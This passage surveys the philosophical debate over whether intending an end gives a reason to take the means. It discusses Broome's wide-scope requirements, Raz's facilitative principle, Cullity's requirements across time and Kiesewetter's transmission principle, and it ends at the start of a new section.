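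These points help with wicked ends, but they do not answer the argument from close cases. However little weight an intention adds, the reasons for and against a trip can differ by even less, so the intention could still determine whether you ought to go. In the Paris case, we judge that you ought to change your mind, and Schroeder's account of why "there is a reason" sounds false does not explain that judgement away.

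Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, uses a test that does not depend on noticing weak reasons. You can avoid being hungry this afternoon by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. Suppose you have only a very slight reason to stay alive. Broome thinks you still ought to stay alive, so avoiding hunger does not count at all in favour of killing yourself. He gives the example to refute a different principle about reasons, but the method also works for intentions. If an intention has any weight, it should prevail when the opposing reason is slight enough.

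Schroeder's best reply is that an intention's weight varies, because a bad end weakens the reason the intention provides. But to avoid ever reversing the balance of the other reasons, an intention would have to weigh almost nothing whenever they were almost balanced. A decision that goes against that balance by 0.1 is much less defective than one that goes against it by 5. If defects reduce an intention's weight, the nearly correct decision should therefore keep more of its weight, but it would have to lose almost all of it to prevent a reversal.

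Schroeder also argues for his principle by comparing two people who avoid incoherence, one by giving up an end and the other by taking the means to it. Only the second has done what the end required. The first has escaped the demand, much as a person escapes a promise when the other party releases her. This suggests that there is a demand to take the means in particular, though it does not show that the demand is a reason. Schroeder says that he does not know what to think about ends if they are intentions, because he is mainly interested in desires. If your desire to see Paris gives you the reason, you had that reason before you decided, and your decision need not have created a new one.

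### Willing an end

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, defends a Kantian view of the will. She argues that the requirement to take the means to one's ends is based on the agent's autonomy, and that it would not exist unless people were also required to have certain ends. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, explains that on Korsgaard's view, to choose an action is to accept a law, meaning a general principle about what gives one reason to act in that way. Someone who chooses a film because she is in the mood for it, for instance, accepts that being in the mood for a kind of film is, other things being equal, a reason to see it. Korsgaard thinks that without a general principle of this kind, we could not distinguish a person's choices from the effects of psychological forces on her. On this view, willing an end commits a person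 to bringing it about, and so to taking the necessary means.

Philosophers disagree about whether this makes an intention a reason. Broome reads Korsgaard as saying it does. Wallace thinks Korsgaard claims only that a person who chooses something takes herself, perhaps mistakenly, to have a reason for it. On Wallace's reading, Korsgaard's view involves no bootstrapping.

Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, writes that willing an end, as opposed to desiring it, "gives us reason to take the means". She adds that there must be a reason to will the end, and that both the end and the means must be morally permissible. Someone who wants to be healthy may feel like exercising, but on this view her reason to exercise depends on her making health her end.

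These conditions exclude the axe-murderer's end and pointless ends, but not going to Paris, which has something to be said for it and is not immoral. If willing an end adds weight of its own, a mistaken decision to go can still make the reasons favour going. If it only allows the merits of the trip to count in favour of buying a ticket, the decision is not a further reason to go and cannot reverse what the reasons favour. Korsgaard's view is then compatible with the conclusion of the bootstrapping objection.

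Wallace's own objection concerns akrasia. A person might decide, against her better judgement, to buy rum, and then skilfully find the one shop that sells it at midnight. She has chosen to buy rum without endorsing a principle in favour of it. Korsgaard suggests that people who give in to temptation treat the moment as an exception. Wallace replies that if the buyer thinks the exception is permissible, she is no longer acting against her judgement, and if she does not, she has chosen without endorsing such a principle. He concludes that commitment to an end calls for taking the means, whether or not the person endorses the end, but does not give her a reason to take them.

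### Intentions formed by sound deliberation

Smith and Piller could rule out every reversal at the moment of decision by counting an intention as sound only if it agrees with the balance of reasons. An intention can turn something a person ought not to do into something she ought to do only if she decided against that balance, and no such intention would count as sound. Sound intentions would also make very little difference, since they would only favour what the person already had enough reason to do.

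A sound intention could still make a difference if circumstances changed later. Suppose the reasons for going to Paris weigh 10, the reasons against weigh 9, and you correctly decide to go. Then a friend announces a party at home on the same weekend, which adds 2 to the reasons for staying. Without your intention, the totals would be 10 for going and 11 for staying, so you ought to stay. If your intention adds 2 to the reasons for going, the totals are 12 and 11, and you ought to go. Your deliberation was faultless, so a mistake in it can't explain this result. Yet if you have booked nothing, told nobody, and can reconsider without losing anything, it seems you should stay for the party.

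Smith could reply that news of the party, like the discovery of an error, is a reason to reopen the question. But if every change that might alter the balance of reasons is a reason to reopen it, the intention never tips that balance. If some changes are too small to justify reconsidering, the trouble of reconsidering may be enough to explain why, even if the intention supplies no reason.

Sound intentions are more likely to affect someone's reasons when the merits leave more than one option open. Smith thinks an intention is a perfectly good tie-breaker, while Brunero proposes a new version of the bootstrapping objection that he also directs against tie-breaking. Those who say only the merits count face a difficulty too. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* argues that deriving all reasons for means from reasons for the end has unacceptable implications when someone has several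 permissible options and can take only one. Suppose Anna could equally well phone her colleague or write to him, and has decided to phone. If her decision makes no difference to her reasons, she seems to have as much reason to buy a stamp as to charge her phone.

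## Wide-scope and narrow-scope requirements

Suppose that deciding to call someone gives Anna no reason to charge her phone. Something still seems wrong if she intends to call, believes she will do so only if she now intends to charge the phone, and does not intend to charge it. Broome argues that intentions can matter to rationality in this way without giving people reasons, because rationality imposes requirements on combinations of attitudes. Anna's attitudes do not fit together, and she can fix that by changing any of them, for instance by deciding to charge the phone or deciding not to call.

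This is a wide-scope requirement because it covers the whole combination. On the rival, narrow-scope view, once Anna intends to call and has this belief about the phone, rationality requires her to intend to charge it.

### The two forms in symbols

Let *E* stand for "she intends the end", *B* for "she believes that she will achieve the end only if she now intends the means", and *M* for "she intends the means". Let *R*(…) mean "rationality requires of her that …". The arrow means "if … then", and such a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

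Narrow scope: (*E* ∧ *B*) → *R*(*M*)

Wide scope: *R*((*E* ∧ *B*) → *M*)

In the narrow-scope form, the requirement covers only *M*. In the wide-scope form it covers the whole conditional, so it amounts to a requirement not to have *E* and *B* without *M*. There are eight possible combinations:

| Intends the end | Believes the means necessary | Intends the means | Wide-scope form | Narrow-scope form |
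|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | she meets it | she meets it |
| yes | yes | no | she violates it | she violates it |
| yes | no | yes | she meets it | does not apply |
| yes | no | no | she meets it | does not apply |
| no | yes | yes | she meets it | does not apply |
| no | yes | no | she meets it | does not apply |
| no | no | yes | she meets it | does not apply |
| no | no | no | she meets it | does not apply |

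She violates the wide-scope form in only one of the eight cases, and she violates the narrow-scope form in that case too. The choice between them can therefore look unimportant. Fink, in *The Property of Rationality*, attributes to Broome the thesis that swapping one form for the other makes no difference to whether someone is fully rational. Kolodny (2007), in *State or process requirements?*, conjectures that the choice has seemed important because philosophers were thinking about processes, the ways a person may revise her attitudes, and not just about the states she may be in.

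If someone intends an end and believes a means is necessary for it, the narrow-scope form implies that rationality requires her to intend the means. The wide-scope form does not imply this, which is why Broome can use it to avoid bootstrapping.

### Blocking detachment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Suppose for now that people ought to do whatever rationality requires of them. The narrow-scope form then supports this argument:

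1. If the man intends to stay in power and has this belief, he ought to intend to kill his rival.
2. He does intend to stay in power, and he does have this belief.
3. So he ought to intend to kill his rival.

On the narrow-scope reading, if you intend an end, you ought to intend the means you believe necessary for it. Given that you intend the end, it follows that you ought to intend the means. Drawing this conclusion is called detachment. The argument is valid, so if the narrow-scope requirement is true, a man who believes he can stay in office only by committing murder could make it true that he ought to intend the murder just by deciding to stay.

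On the wide-scope form, the opening premise is that he ought to make a conditional true: if he intends to stay in power and has this belief, he intends to kill his rival. The conclusion no longer follows. Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, compares the argument to one about a cat. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But even if the cat is on the mat, it does not follow that something is necessarily on the mat, since the cat could have been elsewhere. Likewise, the man could meet the requirement without intending to kill anybody, by giving up his intention to stay in power.

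This also explains the puzzling half of the concertgoer's irrationality, her failure to book a ticket. Once she intends to go and believes that she must now intend to buy a ticket, she is incoherent without that intention, even though her decision to go gives her no additional reason to buy one. By her own judgment, the best way to become coherent is to give up the concert.

A defender of the narrow-scope form could weaken it, so that the man has only some reason to intend the murder. Way replies in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that the weaker claim no longer explains what is wrong with incoherence. His example is someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes she must stand in line for it, but does not intend to stand in line. She is plainly irrational. Yet people are often right not to intend something they have some reason to intend,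 because they have better reasons against it.

Another option is to keep the narrow-scope form and deny that the requirements of rationality give people reasons. Kolodny argues that some requirements on processes are narrow-scope, and that there would be implausible bootstrapping if people had reasons to conform to them. If there are no such reasons, the bootstrapping objection does not refute the narrow-scope form. But Way, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, thinks the form still has implausible consequences. When someone's end is obviously crazy, or her belief about the means is wishful thinking, intending the means would itself be irrational. If she comes to her senses and drops the end, she has not failed to do something rationality required of her.

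Joseph Raz argues that wide scope does not prevent bootstrapping either. Suppose the man has a reason either to give up his ambition or to intend the murder. Each would bring him into line with that reason, so Raz infers that he has a reason to do each, though not to do both. He would then have a reason to intend the murder. Broome's example of lunch and suicide was meant to counter this inference, but Raz is willing to accept that a reason to avoid hunger gives you some reason to kill yourself. Rippon argues that Raz has misunderstood what it means to have "a reason to do this or that". The mistake is easy to make, because someone who hears that she has a reason to order tea or coffee will usually assume that each has something in its favour.

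### From "ought" to "rationality requires"

Broome originally stated his requirement as a claim about what people ought to do. As Cullity puts it, you ought to see to it that, if you intend an end and believe that a certain means is necessary for it, you intend the means. Cullity points out that, given what Broome means by "ought", this is ordinarily true only if you have a decisive reason not to be incoherent.

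He then describes a variant of the toxin puzzle in which you have a decisive reason to be incoherent. The billionaire offers you a million dollars if, until midnight, you intend to drink the toxin by midnight. A pharmacologist offers you a pill. If you take it, then until midnight you will intend to drink the toxin and believe that you must pick up the bottle to do so, but you will not intend to pick up the bottle. The pill is your only way to win the money without getting sick.

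Suppose being in the state a pill produces until midnight would earn you a million dollars. You clearly should take the pill, because the money gives you a decisive reason to be in that state. But the state is surely irrational. A requirement about what you ought to do wrongly implies that you ought to avoid the state, whereas a requirement of rationality correctly implies that the pill will make you irrational.

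By the time Cullity published this case, Broome had already changed his wording for another reason. He admitted in 2005 that using "ought" had been careless, because it implied that people have a reason to be coherent and he had no grounds for saying so. He now writes "rationality requires" and compares rationality to other sources of requirements, such as law, grammar and convention. Convention requires you to shake hands with your right hand, but that doesn't settle whether you have any reason to do so. Broome leaves the same question open about rationality.

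His 2005 formula also splits the belief *B* into two parts. At a given time, rationality requires a person to intend a means if

- she intends the end,
- she believes that the end will come about only if the means does, and
- she believes that the means will come about only if she herself now intends it.

The last condition excludes cases like that of the dentist, who need not intend the pain. In Broome's own example, the Queen must be awake at six to catch her plane, but she need not intend to be, because she expects to be up feeding the corgis anyway.

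The new wording also widens the requirement in one respect. Someone who thinks a friend might surprise her with a concert ticket does not believe that buying one is strictly necessary. But, as Cullity notes, she can still believe that she will in fact go only if she buys one, and that is enough for the new formula. Broome later refined the formula again in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*. This version applies when a person believes that without the means she would, for that reason, not achieve the end, and that if she did not now intend the means, the means would, for that reason, not come about. He says that this applies far more often than Kant's principle that whoever wills an end wills the indispensable means to it, because people seldom believe that a means is indispensable.

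### Three ways to become coherent

Suppose the concertgoer believes that she will get in only if she now intends to buy a ticket, but she still does not intend to buy one. She can become coherent by intending to buy a ticket, by giving up the concert, or by giving up the belief. On the wide-scope view, any of these would satisfy the requirement. Critics object that this treats the three options too equally. Brunero, who defends the wide-scope view, grants that giving up the belief seems less rational than giving up the end, which in turn seems less rational than intending the means.

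The symmetry objection is that the wide-scope form cannot explain these differences. Mark Schroeder presses it using a related requirement, to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. You could meet this requirement by following your conscience, or by deciding that you need not do the thing because you are not going to do it anyway. Schroeder calls the second rationalisation and considers it a vice, but he says that on the wide-scope view it is just as good a way of meeting the requirement. Similarly, the concertgoer would be rationalising if she stopped believing that she needed a ticket because she could not be bothered to buy one.

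Way replies that anyone who violates a wide-scope requirement is irrational, but someone who meets it may still be irrational in some other way. In particular, people should form and revise their attitudes for appropriate reasons, and Way thinks any theory of rationality needs separate principles about this. He suggests, as one possibility, that a belief is a good basis for dropping an attitude only if what is believed would be a reason against that attitude if it were true. The concertgoer's unwillingness to buy a ticket is no evidence that she can get in without one, so it is a bad basis for changing her mind about whether she needs one.

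Schroeder anticipates an answer like this and suspects that it brings back the narrow-scope view. If some other principle forbade you to give up your belief about what you ought to do, you could satisfy both requirements only by intending to do it. Way avoids this because his principle forbids giving up the belief for a bad reason but still allows giving it up for a good one. The concertgoer, too, should stop believing that she needs to buy a ticket if she learns that a friend has a spare.

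In his other paper, Way proposes a requirement that falls between the two forms:

*B* → *R*(*E* → *M*)

If someone believes that the means is necessary, rationality requires that she intend the means if she intends the end. The belief is now outside the requirement, so dropping it no longer counts as meeting the requirement, but makes it cease to apply. Way mentions this as a possible advantage. We still cannot detach a requirement to intend the means, because *E* stays inside the brackets. But the concertgoer would not violate this requirement either if she dropped her belief for convenience. To explain what is wrong with doing that, we still need a principle about evidence or about good reasons for changing one's mind.

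Brunero compares means-end coherence to what W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, a duty that can conflict with others and give way to them. A person can fulfil one such duty while neglecting another. Similarly, someone who becomes means-end coherent by giving up a well-supported belief may violate a requirement to believe what her evidence supports.

It is less clear that there is any difference to explain between giving up an end and intending the means. Way agrees that it is typically irresolute to give up an end just because you are not going to take the means. But the concertgoer believes she ought to stay at home, so it is more rational for her to give up the concert. If the better response varies from case to case, a requirement that always favoured intending the means would be a mistake.

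Kolodny's version of the objection concerns reasoning. If a bolt of lightning knocked one of two inconsistent beliefs out of your head, you would end up in a better state, but not by a rational process. Kolodny thinks that rationality can require you to resolve a conflict in either of two ways only if you could reach each resolution by reasoning from the conflicting attitudes. The concertgoer can reason from her intention to go, and her belief about the ticket, to an intention to buy one. She cannot reason from not intending to buy a ticket to giving up the concert, because reasoning has to start from an attitude, and not intending is only the absence of one.

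Way rejects this test. A person may know that she ought to do something and still fail to intend to do it. She is incoherent, but her belief is entirely rational, and Way thinks it is too much to ask that she be able to reason her way out of something she knows. The concertgoer can rationally give up the concert by reasoning from her belief that the meeting matters more. Kolodny's test does not count this reasoning because that belief is not part of the conflict between her end and the means. It is hard to see why resolving incoherence rationally should have to start from the incoherent attitudes alone.

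### When an intention cannot be given up

The wide-scope view prevents detachment because people can usually give up their ends. Kieran Setiya's objection, as Way presents it, is about someone who cannot. Suppose you intend to smoke, are psychologically unable to drop that intention, and can smoke only if you buy cigarettes. On the wide-scope view, stated in terms of reasons, you have a conclusive reason to either drop that intention or intend to buy cigarettes. Since you can't drop it, you can comply only by intending to buy them. If a reason to do something is an equally strong reason to take any necessary means to it, you then have a conclusive reason to intend to buy cigarettes, even if you ought not to smoke.

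Broome himself accepts a rule that appears to lead to a similar result. Piller quotes it under the name of necessary detachment. If □ means "it is necessary that" and *O* means "it is obligatory that", the rule is:

□*a*, *O*(*a* → *b*), therefore *O*(*b*)

In Broome's explanation of promising, morality requires that if you have promised to do something, you do it. Once you have made the promise, you cannot change the fact that you made it, so Broome treats that fact as necessary. It follows that morality requires you to do what you promised.

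Piller, who had already compared intentions with promises, asks why the same should not hold for the requirement of coherence. He claims that any rule of detachment makes the wide-scope view normatively equivalent to the view that attitudes are reasons.

This claim is too strong. Necessary detachment applies only when a person cannot do anything about the condition. The traveller who has decided on Paris can change her mind, so the rule does not yield a requirement to buy a ticket. She cannot change the fact that she decided yesterday, but the requirement of coherence concerns what she intends now. Piller would need a rule that let us detach a requirement from any condition that happened to be true, and Broome rejects that inference.

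Setiya's smoker is a harder case, because the smoker cannot change the intention to smoke. If this counts as necessity, and the belief about cigarettes is fixed as well, Broome's rule implies that rationality requires the smoker to intend to buy cigarettes. This would be objectionable if "requires" implied that the smoker had a reason to buy them, because the intention to smoke would then have created that reason. Otherwise, the conclusion is only that the smoker will be incoherent without the intention to buy cigarettes, which is true. Replacing "ought" with "rationality requires" thus makes Setiya's case much less troubling, as long as Broome does not also claim that people always have a reason to be rational.

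Way wants to keep a closer link between rationality and reasons, so he has to answer the objection differently. He distinguishes between reasons for an attitude that come from its object and reasons that come from the benefits of having the attitude. If a toxin would make you ill, that is a reason of the first kind against intending to drink it, while a prize for intending to drink it is at best a reason of the second kind in favour. Way argues that a reason of the first kind for one attitude does not transfer to other attitudes that you need in order to have it.

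Way's example is Harry, who has good reason to give money to charity, and so to intend to give it, but cannot bring himself to intend this unless he also intends to tell his colleagues. He will give the money before he has a chance to tell them, and telling them would only irritate them. His reason to give is not a reason to tell, so the merits of giving do not supply the same kind of reason to intend to tell, even though he needs that intention in order to intend to give. Way thinks the reason against intending to smoke without intending to buy cigarettes is simply that you cannot smoke without buying them. This is a fact about smoking and buying, not about the benefits of coherent intentions, so it does not become a reason to intend to buy cigarettes just because you cannot stop intending to smoke.

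The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes another reply, from Bratman, who holds that people have a reason to be coherent only where they can govern themselves. On his view, someone who cannot revise an end has no such reason, and so has no reason that could transfer to the means. But people may not know that they cannot revise an end. A smoker might deliberate carefully about how to get cigarettes without realising that no amount of reflection would have changed the intention to smoke, and this smoker still seems to be self-governing.

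### Requirements across time

Broome's formula applies only to attitudes that a person has at one moment, so it misses much ordinary irrationality. Cullity observes that someone who intends to go to a concert next week may believe that she must buy a ticket, but she will rarely believe that she must intend to buy it now, because she can do it tomorrow. If she keeps thinking this, she will not violate the formula until the concert is about to start, but leaving things until the last moment is often irrational in itself.

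Some ends have no deadline. Cullity imagines someone who intends to become a professional opera singer and believes he will become one only if he has singing lessons, but never gets around to intending to have any. If he never believes that it is now or never, he never violates Broome's formula. Another procrastinator intends to have lessons but does nothing about it. He has all the intentions the formula requires, so the formula cannot explain what is wrong with him.

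Cullity therefore proposes a requirement that spans a period of time. Its first part concerns intending a means. Suppose that throughout the period a person intends an end and believes that he will suitably achieve it only if he intends some particular means by a certain time, *t*. If at the end of the period he believes that *t* has come, rationality requires that he then intend what he believes to be a suitable means. By "suitably" Cullity means without frustrating any of the person's other intended ends. Broome's formula is a special case in which the period is very short.

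In Cullity's example, you intend to go on holiday at Christmas and have believed since January that you must choose a destination by September. If you believe that September has arrived and you still have not chosen one, something has gone wrong. But if you wake up in April convinced that it is September, the fault is not in your planning. Cullity therefore adds the condition that your beliefs about the time follow one another in an orderly way, though they do not have to be true. Someone who forgot to put his watch back at the end of daylight saving may still have been irrational if he did not get to the stop by the time he thought his bus was due.

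The second part covers people who form the right intentions but do nothing. If someone has believed throughout the period that he will suitably achieve his end only by taking a certain means by *t*, and he now believes that it is *t* and that he has not taken it, he must believe that he is taking it or trying to. Cullity requires only a belief because he agrees with Broome that rationality cannot require success, since an unforeseen obstacle does not make anyone irrational. He also thinks someone who wrongly believes he has already taken the means is not irrational for failing to take it.

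Cullity acknowledges an awkward consequence of this. If a pill left you as idle as before but made you believe at each deadline that you had done what was necessary, you would satisfy his requirement without being cured of procrastination. His general strategy for such gaps is to add other requirements, including one not to believe things without clear evidence or some other good reason. The belief induced by the pill would violate that requirement, but the fault would then lie in what you believe, not in your failure to act.

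The requirement also permits some obviously bad means, such as taking a taxi to work and having it wait with the meter running until five o'clock. Someone who does this may still be able to achieve everything he currently intends, in which case the means counts as suitable in Cullity's sense.

The lazy concertgoer does violate Cullity's requirement, because she kept her intention and let the tickets sell out even though she knew she had to buy one before then. The requirement is still wide-scope, so she could also have met it by giving up her intention to go in time. But this also means that the would-be singer could meet it for years without getting anything done, by giving up opera the day before each deadline and taking it up again the day after with a new deadline.

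## How reasons pass from ends to means

If the would-be opera singer has good reason to become a singer, he is neglecting something by not taking lessons, even if he avoids incoherence, because he will not become a singer without them. On a popular view, whatever makes singing opera worthwhile also gives him a reason to take lessons. He would have that reason even if he had never intended to sing, so his intention does not have to create it.

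### Raz's facilitative principle

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, calls his version of this view the facilitative principle. It holds that a person with an undefeated reason to do something (roughly, a reason that no competing reason overrides) has reason to follow any one of the plans that would enable her to do it, but only one. For example, someone with an undefeated reason to be in Oxford has reason to drive there and reason to take the train, but no reason to do both.

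Raz's main example is Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. She feeds the child to stop the crying or to avoid prosecution, but its welfare is not among her ends. It would be strange to say that she has a reason to feed the child but no reason to buy food, and neither reason seems to depend on her ends.

The restriction to undefeated reasons matters when options compete. Raz imagines having time for only one of three good films. He should see A or B rather than C, and the case for A is no better than the case for B. He has a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy one for B, but none to buy one for C. He still has a reason to see C, since it is a good film, but a defeated reason does not pass to the means. The same applies to the concertgoer who decides to go out although she has decisive reason to stay at home. On Raz's principle, she has no reason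 to buy a ticket, and her decision does not give her one.

Raz also appeals to how things look to the person acting. In his reply to critics, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), he says that his reason to take medicine is that the illness threatens his health, not that curing it is his goal. Whatever justified adopting the goal also justifies pursuing it.

Raz does allow that adopting a goal can activate or strengthen a reason, provided that the goal is worth having. On his view, someone who has set out to run a marathon every day in August has a stronger reason to run on the 20th than someone who only wants to find out what a marathon feels like. Requiring that the goal be worth having excludes wicked and pointless goals, but it may not exclude every case of bootstrapping. By the 20th the runner has run nineteen marathons, which could explain why his reason is stronger. On the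 morning of the 1st he has only his decision. If that already strengthens his reason to run, it could decide a close choice between running and resting.

### Whether instrumental rationality is a myth

Raz still has to explain what is wrong with a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows she must make an offer for it, and says she never intends to make one. Following Bratman, he says the fault is in how her mind is working. She is failing to function as an effective agent, which is a defect even if she is better off without the car.

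He then argues that the defect is not specific to means and ends. A teacher who believes he ought to care about teaching well, but doesn't care, is weak-willed about an end. If he does care, and believes good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but never writes any, he is weak-willed about a means. Raz thinks the teacher violates the same standard in both cases. Chronic dithering, too, can stop a person from adopting an end as easily as from pursuing one. Raz concludes that reasoning from ends to means has no distinct set of standards, and that instrumental rationality, as a separate kind of rationality, is a myth.

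David Sobel thinks this conclusion is too dramatic. In *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* (2005), he suggests widening the category to include every failure to follow one's own advice, about ends as well as means. We can detect such failures without knowing whether the advice was good, much as we can tell that an argument is invalid without knowing whether its premises are true. Raz replies that this is a game with words, and that a ditherer has no advice of her own to ignore because she does not yet know her own mind. The label matters little to the bootstrapping dispute, since failing to follow one's own advice could be a fault whether or not the advice created a reason.

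Sobel's other objection is more serious. If you decide to go to a party even though you think it would be crazy to go, and then forget to bring beer, you seem to have made a practical mistake, though you never thought the party worth attending. Raz's remarks about weak-willed people suggest a reply. Someone who guzzles chocolate against his better judgement still likes the taste, so he sees some reason for his end and therefore for the means. But this reply fits badly with the facilitative principle, because the guzzler believes his reason is defeated, and on that principle defeated reasons do not pass to means.

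The lazy concertgoer makes the difficulty clearer, since she has not forgotten anything and is not dithering. She is also not weak-willed about the ticket in the way the teacher is about his comments, because she does not believe she ought to buy one. Raz needs some other general fault to explain her case, perhaps an inability to carry out what she has decided to do, and that is close to the special failure he says does not exist.

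Raz also holds that people can fail to intend the means to their ends without being irrational. Someone may intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years without yet intending any steps towards it. A smoker who intends to give up may believe that stopping at once is the only way, and still be working up the nerve to do it. These cases count against loose statements of means-end coherence, such as Broome's remark that rationality requires us to intend whatever we believe is a necessary means to our ends. They do not refute Broome's more exact formula, which applies only to someone who believes that the means depends on her intending it now.

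In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan says that Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of wider doubts about coherence, and that most philosophers now see no special problem with instrumental rationality. Sylvan disagrees, partly because much of the reasoning they call instrumental does not concern means. When someone knocks before entering a friend's room, for example, knocking is what respecting her privacy consists in on that occasion, not a means of bringing about a state of affairs in which he respects it.

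### Necessary means and the unused ticket

Benjamin Kiesewetter defends a principle about what people ought to do, which he calls the transmission principle:

If a person ought to do something, she also ought to take any necessary means to doing it.

In a variant of the concert example, the concertgoer ought to go and can go only if she buys a ticket, but she will stay at home whether or not she buys one. The transmission principle implies that she ought to buy a ticket, though doing so looks like a waste of money. Raz suggests in a note that if it is certain that someone won't do something, even though she could, she has no reason to facilitate it.

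Kiesewetter, in *Instrumental Normativity*, traces objections of this kind to actualism, the view that what people ought to do can depend on what they will in fact do. Possibilists, including Kiesewetter, hold that it depends only on what they can do. After Stephen White criticised him in *Transmission Failures* (2017), Kiesewetter returned to the dispute in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles* (2018), which discusses an example of Broome's. You ought to see your doctor and must take a day off work to do so, but if you took the day off, you would sit at home feeling anxious instead. Actualists conclude that you ought not to take the day off. They still hold that you ought to see the doctor, because mere reluctance does not cancel an obligation.

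You cannot see the doctor without taking the day off, so actualists are committed to two obligations that you cannot meet together. Kiesewetter argues that this is impossible:

1. Believing the truth about what you can do and ought to do cannot make you irrational.
2. Suppose you believe that you ought to do each of two things and that you cannot do both. Either you do not intend something you believe you ought to do, or you intend two things you believe to be incompatible. You are irrational either way.
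3. So it cannot be true that you ought to do each of two things that you cannot do together.

White replied that the person in the doctor case is already irrational because she is not doing what she judges she should, and that her belief that she ought to go to work is a response to this failure rather than its source. Kiesewetter answers that she might not believe that she ought to see the doctor, and actualists would still say that she ought to go to work. Even when White's description fits, her belief that she ought to go to work can respond to one mistake and still lead to another.

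Kiesewetter accepts that there is something right about going to work if you are not going to see the doctor. He explains it by a wide-scope obligation to make sure that, if you won't see the doctor, you don't take the day off. White objected that this follows trivially from the obligation to see the doctor, since seeing the doctor makes the condition false. It would then be irrelevant that the day off would be wasted. But White's inference relies on the rule that people ought to do whatever is implied by what they ought to do. On that rule, if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it. Kiesewetter adds that the rule also counts against actualism, because if you ought to take the day off and see the doctor, it follows that you ought to take the day off.

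On this account, the concertgoer ought to buy a ticket and use it, and she ought not to buy one and then stay at home. A friend who knows she will stay at home has good reason not to buy her a ticket. But she cannot treat her absence as settled, the way her friend can, while she is deciding whether to go. This defence is weaker if she expects to lose her nerve on the night, because buying the ticket and going are then two separate decisions.

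Kiesewetter had also proposed that a reason to do one thing is an equally strong reason against anything incompatible with it. If two bands play on the same evening, a reason to see one is a reason not to see the other. White gives a counterexample with four equally good ways of achieving an end: *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The first three can be combined, but *z* is incompatible with each of them. If there is a reason of strength 2 for each option, there seem to be three reasons of that strength against *z* and only one against *w*. One would then have to avoid *z*, which is absurd.

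Kiesewetter replies that the three reasons come from the same end, so their weights do not add up, just as those of Cullity's three reasons for driving to the hospital do not. He still restricts his proposal because of cases such as a concert with two ticket counters, where the reason to buy a ticket at one counter is no reason against buying it at the other. The restricted version covers only reasons that a person cannot neglect without some loss.

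### Means that are not necessary

Most ends can be reached in several ways, so a principle that covers only necessary means leaves many ordinary reasons unexplained. Kiesewetter and Gertken, in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, call the simplest remedy the liberal principle. Under this principle, a person who has a final reason to do something has a reason to take every means to it. A final reason is a reason to do something other than as a means to something else one has reason to do.

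Broome agrees with Raz that adopting an end does not give you a reason to pursue it, but he thinks that a reason for an end does not pass to every means to it. His counterexample is killing yourself to avoid an afternoon's hunger. Raz replies that having a better way to avoid hunger does not show that you have no reason at all to take the worse one. He asks whether Broome's verdict would be so clear if your only reason to stay alive were to water a flower that could not last more than two days. But Broome had already supposed that your reason to live was very slight.

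Kiesewetter and Gertken add two cases. In the first, you have promised a friend a birthday surprise, and you could keep the promise by cutting off your hand and giving it to him. In the second, a president could end his mild headache by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of others. On the liberal principle, you have a reason to cut off your hand, and the president has a reason to launch the missile.

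Schroeder's defence of very weak reasons could apply here too. Kiesewetter and Gertken answer that the claim about the missile still seems false when we agree beforehand to count even negligible reasons. Heavily outweighed reasons can also still seem real. If you could save either a thousand valuable paintings or a single one, it is natural to say you have a reason to save the one.

In place of the liberal principle, they propose that final reasons pass to the necessary parts of an optimal means. How good a means is depends on how effective it is, what it costs the person, and whether it stops her from acting on her other final reasons. They also propose a more general principle:

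If a person has a final reason to do something, then she has a reason to take means to doing it.

This is a reason to take some means or other, but not necessarily a reason to take each one. Suppose you can save someone on an island by taking a boat or by swimming for several exhausting hours. Swimming is far from optimal, but it is preferable to doing nothing, because doing nothing goes against your reason to take some means. Similarly, Buridan's ass, which starved between two equal piles of hay, had no decisive reason to eat either pile in particular. But it had decisive reason to eat some hay, and eating either pile would have been a way of doing that.

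The drawback of this solution is that the president who launches the missile to end his headache acts for a reason, and has reason to end the headache, yet has no reason to launch the missile. The distinction between acting for a reason and having a reason to act may seem thin, but it is easier to accept than the claim that a headache can give him a reason to start a nuclear war.

### Intentions as means

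Forming an intention is often a step towards acting on it. Brunero (2024), in *The Primacy of the Practical*, uses this to explain why a reason to do something is usually also a reason to intend to do it. If you have a reason to see an exhibition and need a ticket, the reason passes to buying the ticket. Without an intention to go, you would miss the exhibition just as surely as you would without a ticket. Brunero therefore thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the reason passes to buying the ticket but not to intending to go.

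The intention need not be necessary to achieve the end. Someone who stands to gain by losing a chess match might lose to a strong opponent even while trying to win. But intending to lose makes losing more likely, so the reason to lose passes to the intention on principles that cover helpful but unnecessary means. Brunero sets aside cases like the toxin puzzle, where a prize rewards the intention itself.

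Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way hold the opposite view, that reasons for intentions explain reasons for actions. They describe someone who intends to walk to work and knows that this will give her exercise. She seems to have a reason to intend to get exercise, although this further intention would make no difference. Brunero answers that the further intention could serve as a backup, since she might decide to drive if it clouds over. If she were in a prison where forced labour guaranteed her exercise, it would be much less clear that she had any reason to intend to get it.

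McHugh and Way also argue that acting for a reason always involves carrying out an intention based on that reason. Brunero's counterexample is a sniper who fires at his target knowing that the shot will alert the enemy to his position. The sniper can give a reason for alerting the enemy, which is that the kill is worth the risk, but he does not intend to alert them.

Brunero's view supports Cullity's claim that the same considerations bear on a decision and on the action decided upon. If the merits of Paris give you a reason to go, and that reason passes to the intention because intending to go helps to get you there, then the intention's support comes from the reason you already had, and the intention gives you no additional reason to go.

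### Several permissible ends

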